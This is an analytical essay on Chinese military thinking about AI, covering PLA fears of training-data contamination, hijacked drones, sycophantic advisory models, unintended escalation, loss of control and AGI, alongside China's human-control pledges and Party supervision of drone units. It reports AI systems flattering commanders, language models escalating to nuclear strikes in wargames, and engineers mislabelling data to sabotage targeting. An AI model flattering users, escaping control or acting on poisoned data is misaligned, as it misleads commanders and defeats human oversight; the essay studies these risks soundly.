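An enemy can make the data worse on purpose. Camouflage and decoys mix false information with true, and the writers in Takagi's review thought the two would be difficult to tell apart. They also feared that an adversary might contaminate a system's training data. Unlike a decoy, which fools the system only while it is in view, contaminated training data can change how the system behaves months later, when its owners may have no reason to suspect anything.

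Kong, Chen and Sun want China to control the core technologies itself, including chip design, basic software and the frameworks developers use to build algorithms. Domestic technology would make it harder for a foreign supplier to hide a back door in the system, but it would not stop an enemy from fooling the system with decoys such as inflatable tanks.

A successful intruder might also take control of a weapon. The experts in Bresnick's study were concerned about the PLA's ability to keep its networks secure and maintain communications in a high-intensity war. An enemy who broke into a command network could send orders to a drone, and the drone could carry them out without malfunctioning. Cutting off the network would stop the intruder, but the operator would also lose contact with the drone, which would then have to stop or continue on its own.

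### AI that flatters the commander

In June 2026 the PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is plainly wrong. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" and considered it far more dangerous in military use than in daily life.

The PLA Daily blamed the way models learn, including from human feedback. Developers often train a language model partly on human ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this training can favor agreement over accuracy. In a headquarters, the model might then distort its assessments to support a choice the commander had already made, and omit the alternatives. The newspaper called the result an "information cocoon" and expected it to lead to miscalculations, losses and collateral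 damage.

This failure is a problem for the doctrine that a human must decide. A commander advised by a flattering system still has full authority over the decision, but the advice only repeats the commander's own opinion with supporting calculations. Requiring a second officer's approval may not help much if that officer consults the same system and has the same preferences.

The PLA Daily called for action to protect operations from sycophancy. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at a Dutch institute for international law, makes more specific proposals, recommending better system design and user training, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025). The Dutch army is developing its own language model, DefGPT, to help its operators in wartime. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that the language-model tools the Pentagon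 is rushing to deploy can weaken human thought and communication.

### Robots that kill indiscriminately

In July 2025, Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang warned in the PLA Daily that large-scale use of humanoid robots on the battlefield could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. Dang, in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, reports that they called for ethical and legal research. The newspaper did not give the three writers' affiliations.

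Yuan, Ma and Yue argued that military humanoids "clearly violate" the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. That objection is too broad, because a robot that shot only enemy soldiers would also break the law. Their practical remedy is better. According to a press report that a blog reposted as *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025), they wanted designers to build in constraints that suspend or limit excessive force in time. But a robot would first have to recognise excessive force, and whether force is excessive depends on who the people in front of the robot are and what they are doing.

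Some of the 2023 articles that Takagi reviewed argued that AI does not understand the laws of war and has no ethics or empathy, so it might kill innocent people in a confusing battle. They proposed keeping a human in the loop to regulate its behaviour. Yet the PLA Daily also printed praise that year for humanoid robots because they need no sleep and emotions do not affect them. A lack of emotion could prevent a massacre that would have begun in panic or revenge, but it would also remove the pity that sometimes leads soldiers to stop killing.

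Despite the warning, the newspaper urged researchers to speed up work on humanoid soldiers in August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended in China, according to a Reuters report that TechSpot relayed.

### Machines that start wars or stop obeying

Several writers in Takagi's review feared that military operations would become too fast for political leaders. If a patrol drone mistakes a sharp turn by a foreign drone for an attack and fires, the other side's system may fire back within seconds. By the time either government hears of it, there may be wreckage and casualties, which will make backing down harder.

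In *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Chinese navy's official newspaper, Zhang Long (2024) also thought that AI might lower the threshold for war. He rejected both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything, and wrote that war must serve politics however far the technology develops. That principle is for leaders to follow, and it needs some technical counterpart, such as a delay before a machine may return fire. However, the side that adopts a delay could lose the first exchange.

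The August 2026 article by Kong, Chen and Sun contains the fullest set of remedies for loss of control. It covers military AI agents, which can identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions without a person operating them directly. Kong, Chen and Sun argue that agents become less predictable as they become more autonomous, and that an agent that misjudges a complicated battle could do irreparable damage or even start a catastrophic chain reaction. The defence ministry also used the term "loss of control" (*shikong*) in its March statement on military AI.

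Kong, Chen and Sun also expect agents to improve their own algorithms as they gain combat experience. They count this as a strength but admit that it makes the agents harder to define. It also makes them harder to test, because an agent that passed every test may behave differently after weeks of learning in combat.

To prevent loss of control, the authors want developers to consider safety at every stage, in the algorithms, the system's architecture and the hardware. They call for several "safety valves" and emergency mechanisms to keep an agent's behaviour within controllable limits at all times. They would also decide in advance which tasks people lead and which an agent performs alone. The article omits details that matter a great deal for an agent such as a missile in flight, including how a safety valve would work and whether it would shut the agent down or order it back to base.

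The other two risks they describe are less dramatic. If an agent decides to kill, it may be unclear who is responsible, so they propose ethical red lines and rules that divide responsibility among the people involved. Officers who depend on agents may also lose their own skills, and if an enemy then disables the agents, the army's fighting power could drop sharply. To prevent this, they recommend continuing to train people in command and combat skills.

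This last risk is easy to underrate because it grows when the technology works well. Operators stay alert when an agent is unreliable, but after a few years with a reliable one, the officers who are supposed to take over from it may have had little practice.

### Rong and Hu on artificial general intelligence

Most of these articles are about systems that exist or soon could. Rong and Hu (2025) looked further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which the PLA Daily gave a full page on 21 January 2025. The newspaper's introduction to the article describes AGI as human-level intelligence.

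Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains its most senior commanders. Hu is a PLA insider with no apparent bias against computers. He is a professor who held the rank of major general, and he was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi personally signed the order for one of Hu's military awards. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

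The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest idea common in Chinese industrial policy. Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI". Their English translator reasonably takes this as a sign that they mean AI with human-level abilities. Rong and Hu also reject the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons, because they expect it to accelerate scientific progress.

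The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. Rong and Hu accept that AGI could reduce such mistakes through better predictions, which might prevent wars. But they think its opacity would also create an "artificial intelligence fog", and that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident enough to take desperate gambles. They also expect AGI to favour the attacker. The best defence would then be to strike first, and each side would have to worry that the other would attack first for the same reason.

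Rong and Hu's discussion of deterrence raises a dilemma. An AGI weapon that has to wait for human permission to fire will frighten an enemy much less, but letting it fire without permission means a machine decides who lives and who dies. Rong and Hu mention research, which they attribute to Cornell University, in which language models playing wargames suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They do not choose between the two options.

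They ask just as openly whether humans could control a powerful AGI at all, and leave the question for "deep reflection". They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent.

Rong and Hu also worry about how an AGI could use language to manipulate people. They borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that a computer doesn't need to send killer robots, because it can get people to pull the trigger. They write that an AGI could form intimate relationships with people, change what they believe and make it hard for them to tell what is real. Malicious people could use it to control a population's will to fight. Rong and Hu also wonder whether humans might come to worship AGI as a new deity.

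Rong and Hu's remedies are human oversight and an AI "aligned" to human values. One of their arguments for oversight is weak. They write that AI must remain subject to human control because people may misuse it in moments of passion or impulse. But a person who misuses a weapon on impulse is already a human in control of it. A second person or institution with the power to overrule the first would help. In the PLA this would presumably be the Party, though Rong and Hu do not mention it.

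The article is poor evidence that the PLA has a plan for AGI. Much of it consists of questions and of ideas from foreign thinkers, and the translator found no visible follow-up. In 2025 and 2026 the PLA's discussion turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The article does show that a prominent PLA scholar could ask in the official newspaper whether humans would lose control of AGI, and that the editors thought the question deserved a page.

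### Which fears concern political control

Most of these fears would be familiar in any army. Takagi found the same concerns in American writing, and Bresnick notes that the US military also appears to struggle with trustworthy AI, network security and wartime communications. The Chinese authors generally present the failures as military, technical or ethical problems. Kong, Chen and Sun, for example, propose remedies that don't involve political officers or Party committees.

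Some of the failures would threaten the Party's control of the PLA. Hijacking is the clearest case because, like a mutiny, it would take an obedient weapon away from the Party. The hijacker could be a Chinese officer with the right passwords, who would probably find hijacking easier than a foreigner would.

Unintended escalation is dangerous for every government, but in China it also raises a constitutional problem. The Chairman Responsibility System requires Xi to approve troop operations. If two drones started a war by mistake, he would lose the most important decision the system reserves for him, even though no officer had disobeyed. In the PLA, Zhang Long's principle that war must serve politics means that war must serve the Party.

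An AI system that flatters its users could disrupt the joint leadership of a unit by a commander and a political commissar. If the two disagreed about a plan, each might consult the same system and receive an answer supporting their own view. The Party committee would then have to choose between two computer-generated assessments with no obvious way to tell which was sound.

The persuasive machines that Rong and Hu worry about may affect the Party most directly. The Party's political education of soldiers consists largely of talking to them. An AI that soldiers trusted more than their political instructor could weaken that education, particularly if an enemy had trained the AI. The Party could try to use the same technology to teach soldiers, but it would then depend on whoever built and ran the system.

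Even the safety valves that Kong, Chen and Sun recommend raise the political question of who controls them. A brigade commander who can shut down the brigade's drones when they malfunction can also shut them down when Xi has ordered them to attack. If only Beijing can shut them down, a mutinous commander can't block Xi's order, but a loyal commander who has lost contact with Beijing can't stop drones that are heading for his own troops.

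## China's public pledges of human control and its weapons programmes

China's leaders have promised in public that people will stay in control of AI. The most senior of them, Xi, did so on 17 July 2026 when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" that remains "always under human control". To achieve this, he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He also said that governments must keep improving their measures against loss of control.

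As far as outsiders know, Xi had not spoken before about losing control of AI in particular, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. In January, Xi had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session. Arcesati also warns that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

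Xi did not mention weapons or the armed forces. The official commentary that followed also covered only civilian matters. Two days later, four Xinhua journalists explained what keeping AI under human control involved, in an article that the PLA's website also carried (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Their examples were an amended cybersecurity law, rules for deepfakes and generative AI, and ethical standards. On 29 July, Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua (2026) discussed Xi's speech in an essay in the PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper. They argued that AI safety is fundamentally a technical problem that technical progress must solve, and they did not discuss weapons either.

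### Warnings about military AI

China's defence ministry addressed military AI in a statement of 11 March 2026, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, was answering a questioner who cited reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had relied heavily on AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that unrestricted military use of AI could make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* come true.

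The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English, but only the English version says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version states the more general principle that people must lead military applications of AI. A translator may have added a stock phrase, but foreign readers still got a firmer promise than PLA officers did. Jiang also objected to AI influencing decisions about war "excessively", which would still allow it considerable influence.

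The most alarming language appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI might develop goals that people do not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in the blog post *Trump on superintelligence*. jacquesthibs also notes that some Chinese readers interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely as an "intelligence burst", and that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

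Qing Yuan also writes that armies are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that AI command systems are shortening the time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. The essay does not name the armies, but it blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says have damaged trust between the major powers and made it harder to cooperate on controlling military AI.

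The remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and hold long-term talks on limiting autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan argues for this approach because rivals cannot reach a comprehensive agreement soon, which is probably true. But cooperation on less sensitive subjects would be a slow response if AI is already slipping out of human control.

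### The ban China supports at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 China's delegation told the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, rejected negotiations on new law at that meeting, so China looked like the major power most open to a ban. In October 2019 its delegation to the General Assembly went further and called for a legally binding agreement to prevent "automated killing by machines".

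What China would ban depends on its definition of these weapons, which has five parts:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It is autonomous, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate, so it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It evolves. By interacting with its environment it learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

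China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used these same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, a term that leaves room for acceptable ones. The ban is usually read as applying only to weapons that have all five. According to a Lawfare analysis of an earlier Chinese paper, the description is very narrow and has many exclusions.

Suppose an army launches a drone over an enemy coast to destroy air-defence radars. The drone circles for two hours, picks up a signal, classifies the source as a radar and dives into it. Nobody approved the attack or knew in advance which radar the drone would hit. China's ban would still not cover the drone, which lacks three of the five characteristics because an operator could have called it back by radio, it attacks only radars, and its software does not change in flight. If the enemy jams the radio, the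 operator can no longer recall the drone, and it is unclear whether China would then regard it as unstoppable.

The same drone would count as an autonomous weapon under US policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies the term to any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive regulates such weapons but does not ban them.

Kania (2020), in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, finds China's definition perplexing because no army seems to want a weapon that its own operators cannot stop. An indiscriminate weapon would also break the existing law of war, which requires soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Kania concludes that China was presenting itself as a supporter of the ban movement while continuing to develop many kinds of autonomous weapon. She connects this with what Chinese strategists call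 "legal warfare", which means using law to constrain an adversary while evading those constraints oneself.

Chinese delegates to the Geneva talks did not consider the definition narrow, according to interviews in a study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*. They thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

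PLA writers do want at least one thing the definition describes. The self-improving agents that Kong, Chen and Sun welcomed come close to what China calls "evolution" at the UN. But the ban wouldn't cover an agent with one of their safety valves, if it worked, because people could stop the agent. So the PLA could build weapons that learn in combat without violating the ban China has proposed.

China still states its position in general terms. In a paper dated 27 November 2025, China (2025) told the treaty's members that military AI should help maintain peace, comply with international law and minimise collateral casualties. It also preferred to keep the talks within this treaty. The treaty's expert group works by consensus, so any major power can block an agreement, including one that would bind China.

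### The weapons China is developing

Speaking to the Politburo on 30 July, thirteen days after his Shanghai speech, Xi told the PLA to make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build "an intelligent military system", according to a Xinhua report relayed in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). He called combat capability the ultimate test of military modernisation and asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions. Varma's account does not mention human control, but this is weak evidence that Xi ignored the subject, because outsiders see only summaries of these sessions.

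The PLA has long wanted weapons that find their own targets. In 2011 its official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The radar-hunting drone would fit that description well. A weapon that distinguishes between targets is not indiscriminate, so a weapon can meet the PLA's definition and still fall outside the ban that China supports in Geneva.

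Kania collected the public evidence on such weapons up to 2020. The Chinese military had reportedly converted old tanks and aircraft to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and the aircraft might be used to overwhelm air defences in an invasion of Taiwan. A state shipbuilder had unveiled an unmanned warship called JARI, and the navy was reportedly developing submarines that used AI. A senior designer at a state missile company said that future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of AI and autonomy", and that commanders could steer them in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or fire them and let them operate on their own.

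Chinese companies were also selling armed drones abroad. In November 2019, a month after China's delegation condemned automated killing at the UN, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that some Chinese manufacturers were advertising drones to Middle Eastern buyers as capable of full autonomy, including targeted strikes. Kania thinks he may have been referring to a product made by the company Ziyan. Such advertising suggests that the sellers saw no need to hide this kind of autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the drones work as promised.

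Despite this activity, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully matched its own definition of an AI weapon. Her survey is more than six years old, and the PLA has probably advanced a great deal since. Newer photographs of hardware would not show whether it has now fielded one, because observers cannot tell from a drone's appearance whether a person is flying it. A software update could also make a remotely controlled aircraft much more autonomous without changing its shape. Governments may also exaggerate or conceal what their weapons can do.

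It is hard to show that China has broken its pledges. Xi's speech did not cover weapons, and the Chinese delegation openly excluded development and production from the ban it supported. An "intelligent military system" could also keep people in charge, as those who write about command in the PLA Daily say they want. The English version of Jiang's statement is the firmest promise, but China could still argue about which weapons are "relevant" and how much supervision amounts to control.

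Detailed rules would make the pledges easier to check. Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 and no public PLA policy on testing autonomous weapons. The PLA may have secret rules. If not, its engineers have a general principle but no instructions about how much human control to build into a missile.

### Fear, diplomacy or both

China's leaders may really fear losing control of AI. Policymakers there have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *Qiushi* is a journal for the Party's own officials, so its warning was not only for foreigners. The PLA's specialists have published similar fears for years. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, offers a plausible reason why the leadership would take more interest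 now. Beijing could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, but Chinese models are now close to the frontier.

However, the leaders may not fear quite the same thing as foreign researchers. Arcesati sees no clear sign that they worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match those its developers intended. But she thinks the mention of risks "inherent" in AI in Xi's speech may be a sign of concern about flaws in how models are designed.

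There is also good evidence that the pledges serve diplomatic aims. Jiang criticised American conduct and nobody else's. Almost immediately after promising human control, Xi called for opposition to countries that put their own security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promoted a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

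China has also been selective about AI risk. Beijing has talked about human extinction in one setting. Yet according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), it has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing may be choosing its words according to who benefits.

China has also made such pledges jointly with Washington, which it would have little reason to do if they were only a way to embarrass Washington. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted to keep people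 involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the talks adds little to this, as jacquesthibs notes. Agreements this general commit neither side to much, so they are only modest evidence of sincerity.

The most likely explanation is that China's leaders are worried about AI and also see a diplomatic advantage in saying so. Lu suggests this when she writes that credible global leadership requires China to engage with other countries' concerns. But this explanation fits almost any evidence, so it is informative only with some idea of which motive the leaders would put first if the two conflicted.

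China's development of autonomous weapons does not show whether its pledges of human control are sincere. A government can fear such weapons and build them anyway because it expects its rival to do so. China's narrow definition at the UN of the weapons to be banned is not proof of bad faith either. A leader afraid of losing control would most fear a weapon that rewrites itself and cannot be stopped, and might sincerely ban that weapon while keeping all the others.

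Better evidence would come from decisions that required China to give something up. If the United States offered to accept strict limits on autonomous weapons, a Chinese government that was afraid of these weapons would have good reason to agree and to accept inspections of its own forces, while one that mainly wanted to embarrass the Americans would probably find new objections. China could also drop the requirement in its definition that nobody can stop the weapon, which would extend the ban to many more drones, perhaps including its own. Inside the PLA, the most convincing evidence would be a weapon that commanders wanted but the leadership delayed or cancelled because operators could not reliably stop it. Secret orders on human control would also be good evidence because they would not be written for a foreign audience, but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

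Some decisions would be ambiguous even if they required China to give something up. Media reports suggest that China may restrict foreign access to its open-source models. Arcesati points out that this could come from real concern about alignment or from a wish to stop Chinese technology leaking abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another contributor to the forum, expects more testing of AI models before their release. Such testing would show that the government takes AI risk seriously in general, but it would not show how the government treats its missiles.

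### Which human is in control

Even if sincere, the pledges leave open who should have control. In Chinese, Xi's phrase refers to humankind (*renlei*) and Jiang's to people (*ren*), and neither specifies a rank or an institution. A mutinous general who approved every shot his drones fired would satisfy both pledges. China's definition at the UN has the same gap, because intervention by anyone, even a hijacker, would make a weapon less than fully autonomous.

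Domestic writers have narrowed the phrase a little. Two days before Xi's speech, Wen Ping (2026) argued in *Qiushi* that technology must always remain a tool of humans. Wen worried that AI might decide how society distributes information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people could neither understand nor question it. Wen calls for AI whose decisions people can trace, explain and hold someone accountable for, but does not specify who should enforce that accountability. Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua are more definite about the purpose of control. They want to ensure that people always use AI to protect the national interest, which in China the Party defines, and to improve the public's wellbeing.

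On paper, the PLA's Chairman Responsibility System suggests that the human with final control is Xi. But he can't watch every drone or approve every target, so he needs other people to exercise control for him and a way to know that they are doing it loyally. The PLA has so far relied on political officers and Party committees for this, but they were set up to supervise soldiers rather than AI systems.

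## Party supervision of units made of machines

Suppose the CMC, with Xi's approval, orders a brigade on China's south-east coast to move to a port overnight and prepare to attack ships. The order goes from the joint operations centre to a theatre command and then to the brigade, and officers read it at every headquarters. The Party has placed people among those officers to notice if something is politically wrong. If the brigade consists mostly of drones, many of these people have nobody left to supervise.

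### An order reaches a brigade of soldiers

The plan needs the usual approval from the brigade's Party committee, commissar and commander. According to *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026), the committee's inner group, the standing committee, is the unit's highest decision-making body and handles all "major issues". An attack on shipping would surely count as a major issue.

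These checks mostly slow the brigade down when an order is genuine, but they become valuable if the commander is a mutineer. Suppose he tells the brigade that the CMC wants it to drive inland and surround the provincial government. Committee members can ask to see the order. The commissar can refuse to approve the plan and check with the commissar at the next headquarters. Even a commander who has won over his commissar, or locked him up, still needs the battalions and companies, and each of those has a political officer of its own.

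The last check is that soldiers may refuse. This check is practical rather than formal, because discipline requires them to obey. But soldiers who expected to deploy to the coast will wonder why they are being sent to the city, and a brigade can't surround anything if its drivers stay in barracks.

The Party works hard on this last check. In *当兵就要上战场* ("A soldier must go to the battlefield"), a PLA Daily essay of September 2026, Liu Xiaowei argues that an army's fighting power depends on soldiers knowing who they carry guns for. Liu describes a political instructor in a border regiment who asked soldiers during a break in training why they were guarding that place. Some answered that it was Chinese soil or that their home towns lay behind them. Others recalled promising, when they joined the Party, to sacrifice everything for it and for the people. Such lessons at least teach soldiers whose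 orders count, though soldiers who know the right answers aren't necessarily loyal.

### The same order with drones

Now suppose the brigade has replaced 500 of its soldiers with drones and ten operators, and the commander gives the same false order. The drones would not recognize that the provincial government is an odd target, so the commander needs only the ten operators to cooperate, or perhaps only their passwords.

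A commander planning a mutiny is less likely to be exposed if he needs ten operators rather than 500 soldiers. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the probability that at least one does so is about 99 per cent with 500 soldiers (1 − 0.99^500) and about 10 per cent with ten operators (1 − 0.99^10). These figures are only an illustration, because real soldiers influence each other and one alarm may not stop a mutiny. But ten people can keep a secret more easily than 500, and the commander may be able to choose the ten himself.

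The company's Party branch also loses most of its purpose. A drone can't join the Party, and the political instructor has only a few operators and mechanics to teach. Mao's Sanwan reform was meant to reach the lowest level of the army, which is also where machines seem likely to gain the most freedom. Iida (2020), writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that PLA authors expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting while people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* (2024), likewise describes drones and robotic dogs in forward units gaining more freedom to move and fire while people keep command at headquarters. This would leave the Party with very few supervisors at the front, though it would still have plenty at headquarters.

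Liu's essay includes among its heroes Qiu Shaoyun, who was lying hidden during the Korean War when an incendiary bomb set him alight. He kept still as he burned so as not to reveal the position. Liu attributes such acts to belief. A drone would also hold its position while burning, but without belief. However, the Party also relies on belief to turn soldiers against a commander who betrays the Party, and a drone's obedience does not serve that purpose.

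The checks higher up remain. The brigade's committee can still vote on the plan, the commissar can report to the next level, and discipline inspectors can investigate the operators. The people who fuel, arm and repair the drones may also notice that something is wrong, though small drones need few such people. The theatre command might see 500 drones flying the wrong way, but it could have only minutes to react, compared with hours for a column of trucks.

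A commissar can also take over command. In March 1988 the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain in directing the fight against Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef, according to the same study of commissars. Since 2014 the PLA has pushed political officers to learn more about operations, partly to prepare them for such emergencies. In a drone unit, the commissar would also need the access codes, which a mutinous commander would presumably change beforehand, and enough technical knowledge to use them.

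### Supervising the people behind the software

When a commander gives soldiers an order, they can think about it. With drones, much of that thinking was done months or years earlier by the people who wrote and trained the software. The way these systems work suggests that Party supervision would have to reach those people, but the PLA has not explained in public how it would do this.

Party supervisors would need to start with whoever writes the rules of engagement, the instructions on what a force may attack, where and when. Soldiers know without written instructions that they shouldn't bombard their own government, but for a drone somebody has to write that rule down and decide who may remove it. A rule against attacking anything in Beijing would protect Xi from a mutineer's drones, but it would prevent him from using drones against mutineers who had occupied part of the city.

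The engineers who train the models have a less visible kind of power, because they choose the examples from which a system learns to recognise targets. An engineer who deliberately mislabelled enough images might make the drones ignore one unit's vehicles, and a commissar would see no sign of this in the plan of attack. An inspector would have to examine the data and test the trained model to catch it, which takes different skills from leading study sessions on Xi's speeches.

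Software can also change after inspection, so a drone that was safe in spring may be running a different program by autumn. Some of the changes may come from the troops. The PLA Daily's *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (July 2026), about an upgrade to a "digital staff officer", opens with a senior engineer watching code on a screen late at night in a unit's own workshop, beside a kitbag still muddy from the training ground. Working this close to the troops probably improves the software. But if units all over the country can alter their own systems, an office in Beijing that checks only what manufacturers deliver will miss many of the changes.

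The PLA could build its two-leader rule into the machines. A drone would accept a mission only if both the commander and the commissar had digitally signed the order, and especially sensitive missions could also require the theatre command's signature. This would restore some of the protection lost when machines replaced the brigade's soldiers. It would not help if the commander and commissar conspired, and whoever maintained the signature software could disable it. The Party might then have to worry more about a handful of programmers, who may not belong to the brigade, than about the ten operators.

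### Collective decisions at machine speed

In 2021 the PLA Daily wrote that war was entering an age of kills within seconds. No party committee can vote that fast. The PLA has an emergency rule that lets one leader decide and has the committee review the decision later. In a fast battle between drones, that rule would apply to almost every decision.

According to The Washington Times (2025), Larry Wortzel, a former American military attaché in Beijing, thinks that giving commissars equal authority with commanders may hinder rapid decisions with AI. This objection is convincing if the two leaders have to agree during the fight, but they could make many of the decisions beforehand, which would suit the PLA Daily's formula that humans plan and AI executes. For the brigade at the port, the committee could authorise attacks on warships within 50 kilometres for six hours, forbid attacks on ferries,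 and specify when the drones must return, and the drones could then act without a further vote.

Deciding in advance preserves collective leadership, but the committee's members have to foresee situations that they used to judge as they arose. If a warship sails close behind a ferry, the drones will apply whatever the committee wrote, or the engineers' interpretation of it.

The committee might be better able to examine an operation afterwards. Drones can record what they detected, which orders they received and what they did, so the committee would rely less on the memory and honesty of the officers involved and more on whoever kept the records.

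A May 2020 article in the PLA Daily was more pessimistic, warning that human oversight might weaken greatly or even disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. It described an automated battlefield where an AI system quickly selects targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and designs the strikes. It argued that countries will take such risks with unreliable technology because no great power dares to fall behind, and called this a prisoner's dilemma. The article was about strategic stability rather than the authority of Party committees in particular, but the same competition would put pressure on a committee whose deliberations slowed down the brigade.

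### Whether AI centralises command

Analysts disagree about whether AI will concentrate command at the top of the PLA or force its leaders to delegate more. Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that it will concentrate command. Mayer concludes that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the PLA's National Defense University, presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions rather than delegate them. Senior leaders could use AI to follow operations in detail, which would tighten the Party's control and might make the PLA less agile. The evidence for this reading is thin, because the work Mayer cites for it does not match the bibliography entry. The prediction is still plausible, since the system already sends so many decisions to one man.

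Wortzel expects the opposite pressure because he thinks AI systems will increasingly require "rapid, decentralized responses". The underlying problem is older than AI. *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024), a paper from the Association of the United States Army, discusses the relationship between Party control and mission command.

Some Chinese scholars also expect decentralisation. Jia and Wang (2020), civilians at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argue that AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. They expect this to produce decentralised networks that change shape during a battle, and that fight more effectively and survive damage better than older structures. They limit the claim to campaigns and tactics, so it doesn't imply that Beijing would give up strategic decisions.

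The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by centralisation. Suppose a group of drones, following rules from the theatre command, now chooses when to attack, a decision a company commander used to make. The commander has lost authority on both accounts, but Jia and Wang's treats the change as decentralisation because no headquarters directs each drone, while Mayer's could treat it as centralisation because senior officers set the rules and watch the results.

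Disagreement remains about what happens when communications fail. While the links work, leaders in Beijing can watch a battle and interfere as much as they like. If an enemy jams the links, commanders can no longer intervene, so the bounded autonomy that Jaehwan Lim found in the PLA Daily is little help. Exercises would be better evidence on this question than textbooks. If PLA units regularly practised with drones that kept attacking after losing contact, that would show the leadership had accepted delegation in practice, whatever its theorists wrote.

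### The virtual commander

Researchers at the National Defense University have put an AI in command of the whole PLA, but only in simulations. A team led by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing built the "virtual commander" at the university's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang and described it in a Chinese journal in May 2024. Chen reports that it held supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch and learned as it played. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, it ran these games with no human in the loop, identifying new threats and devising plans to meet them.

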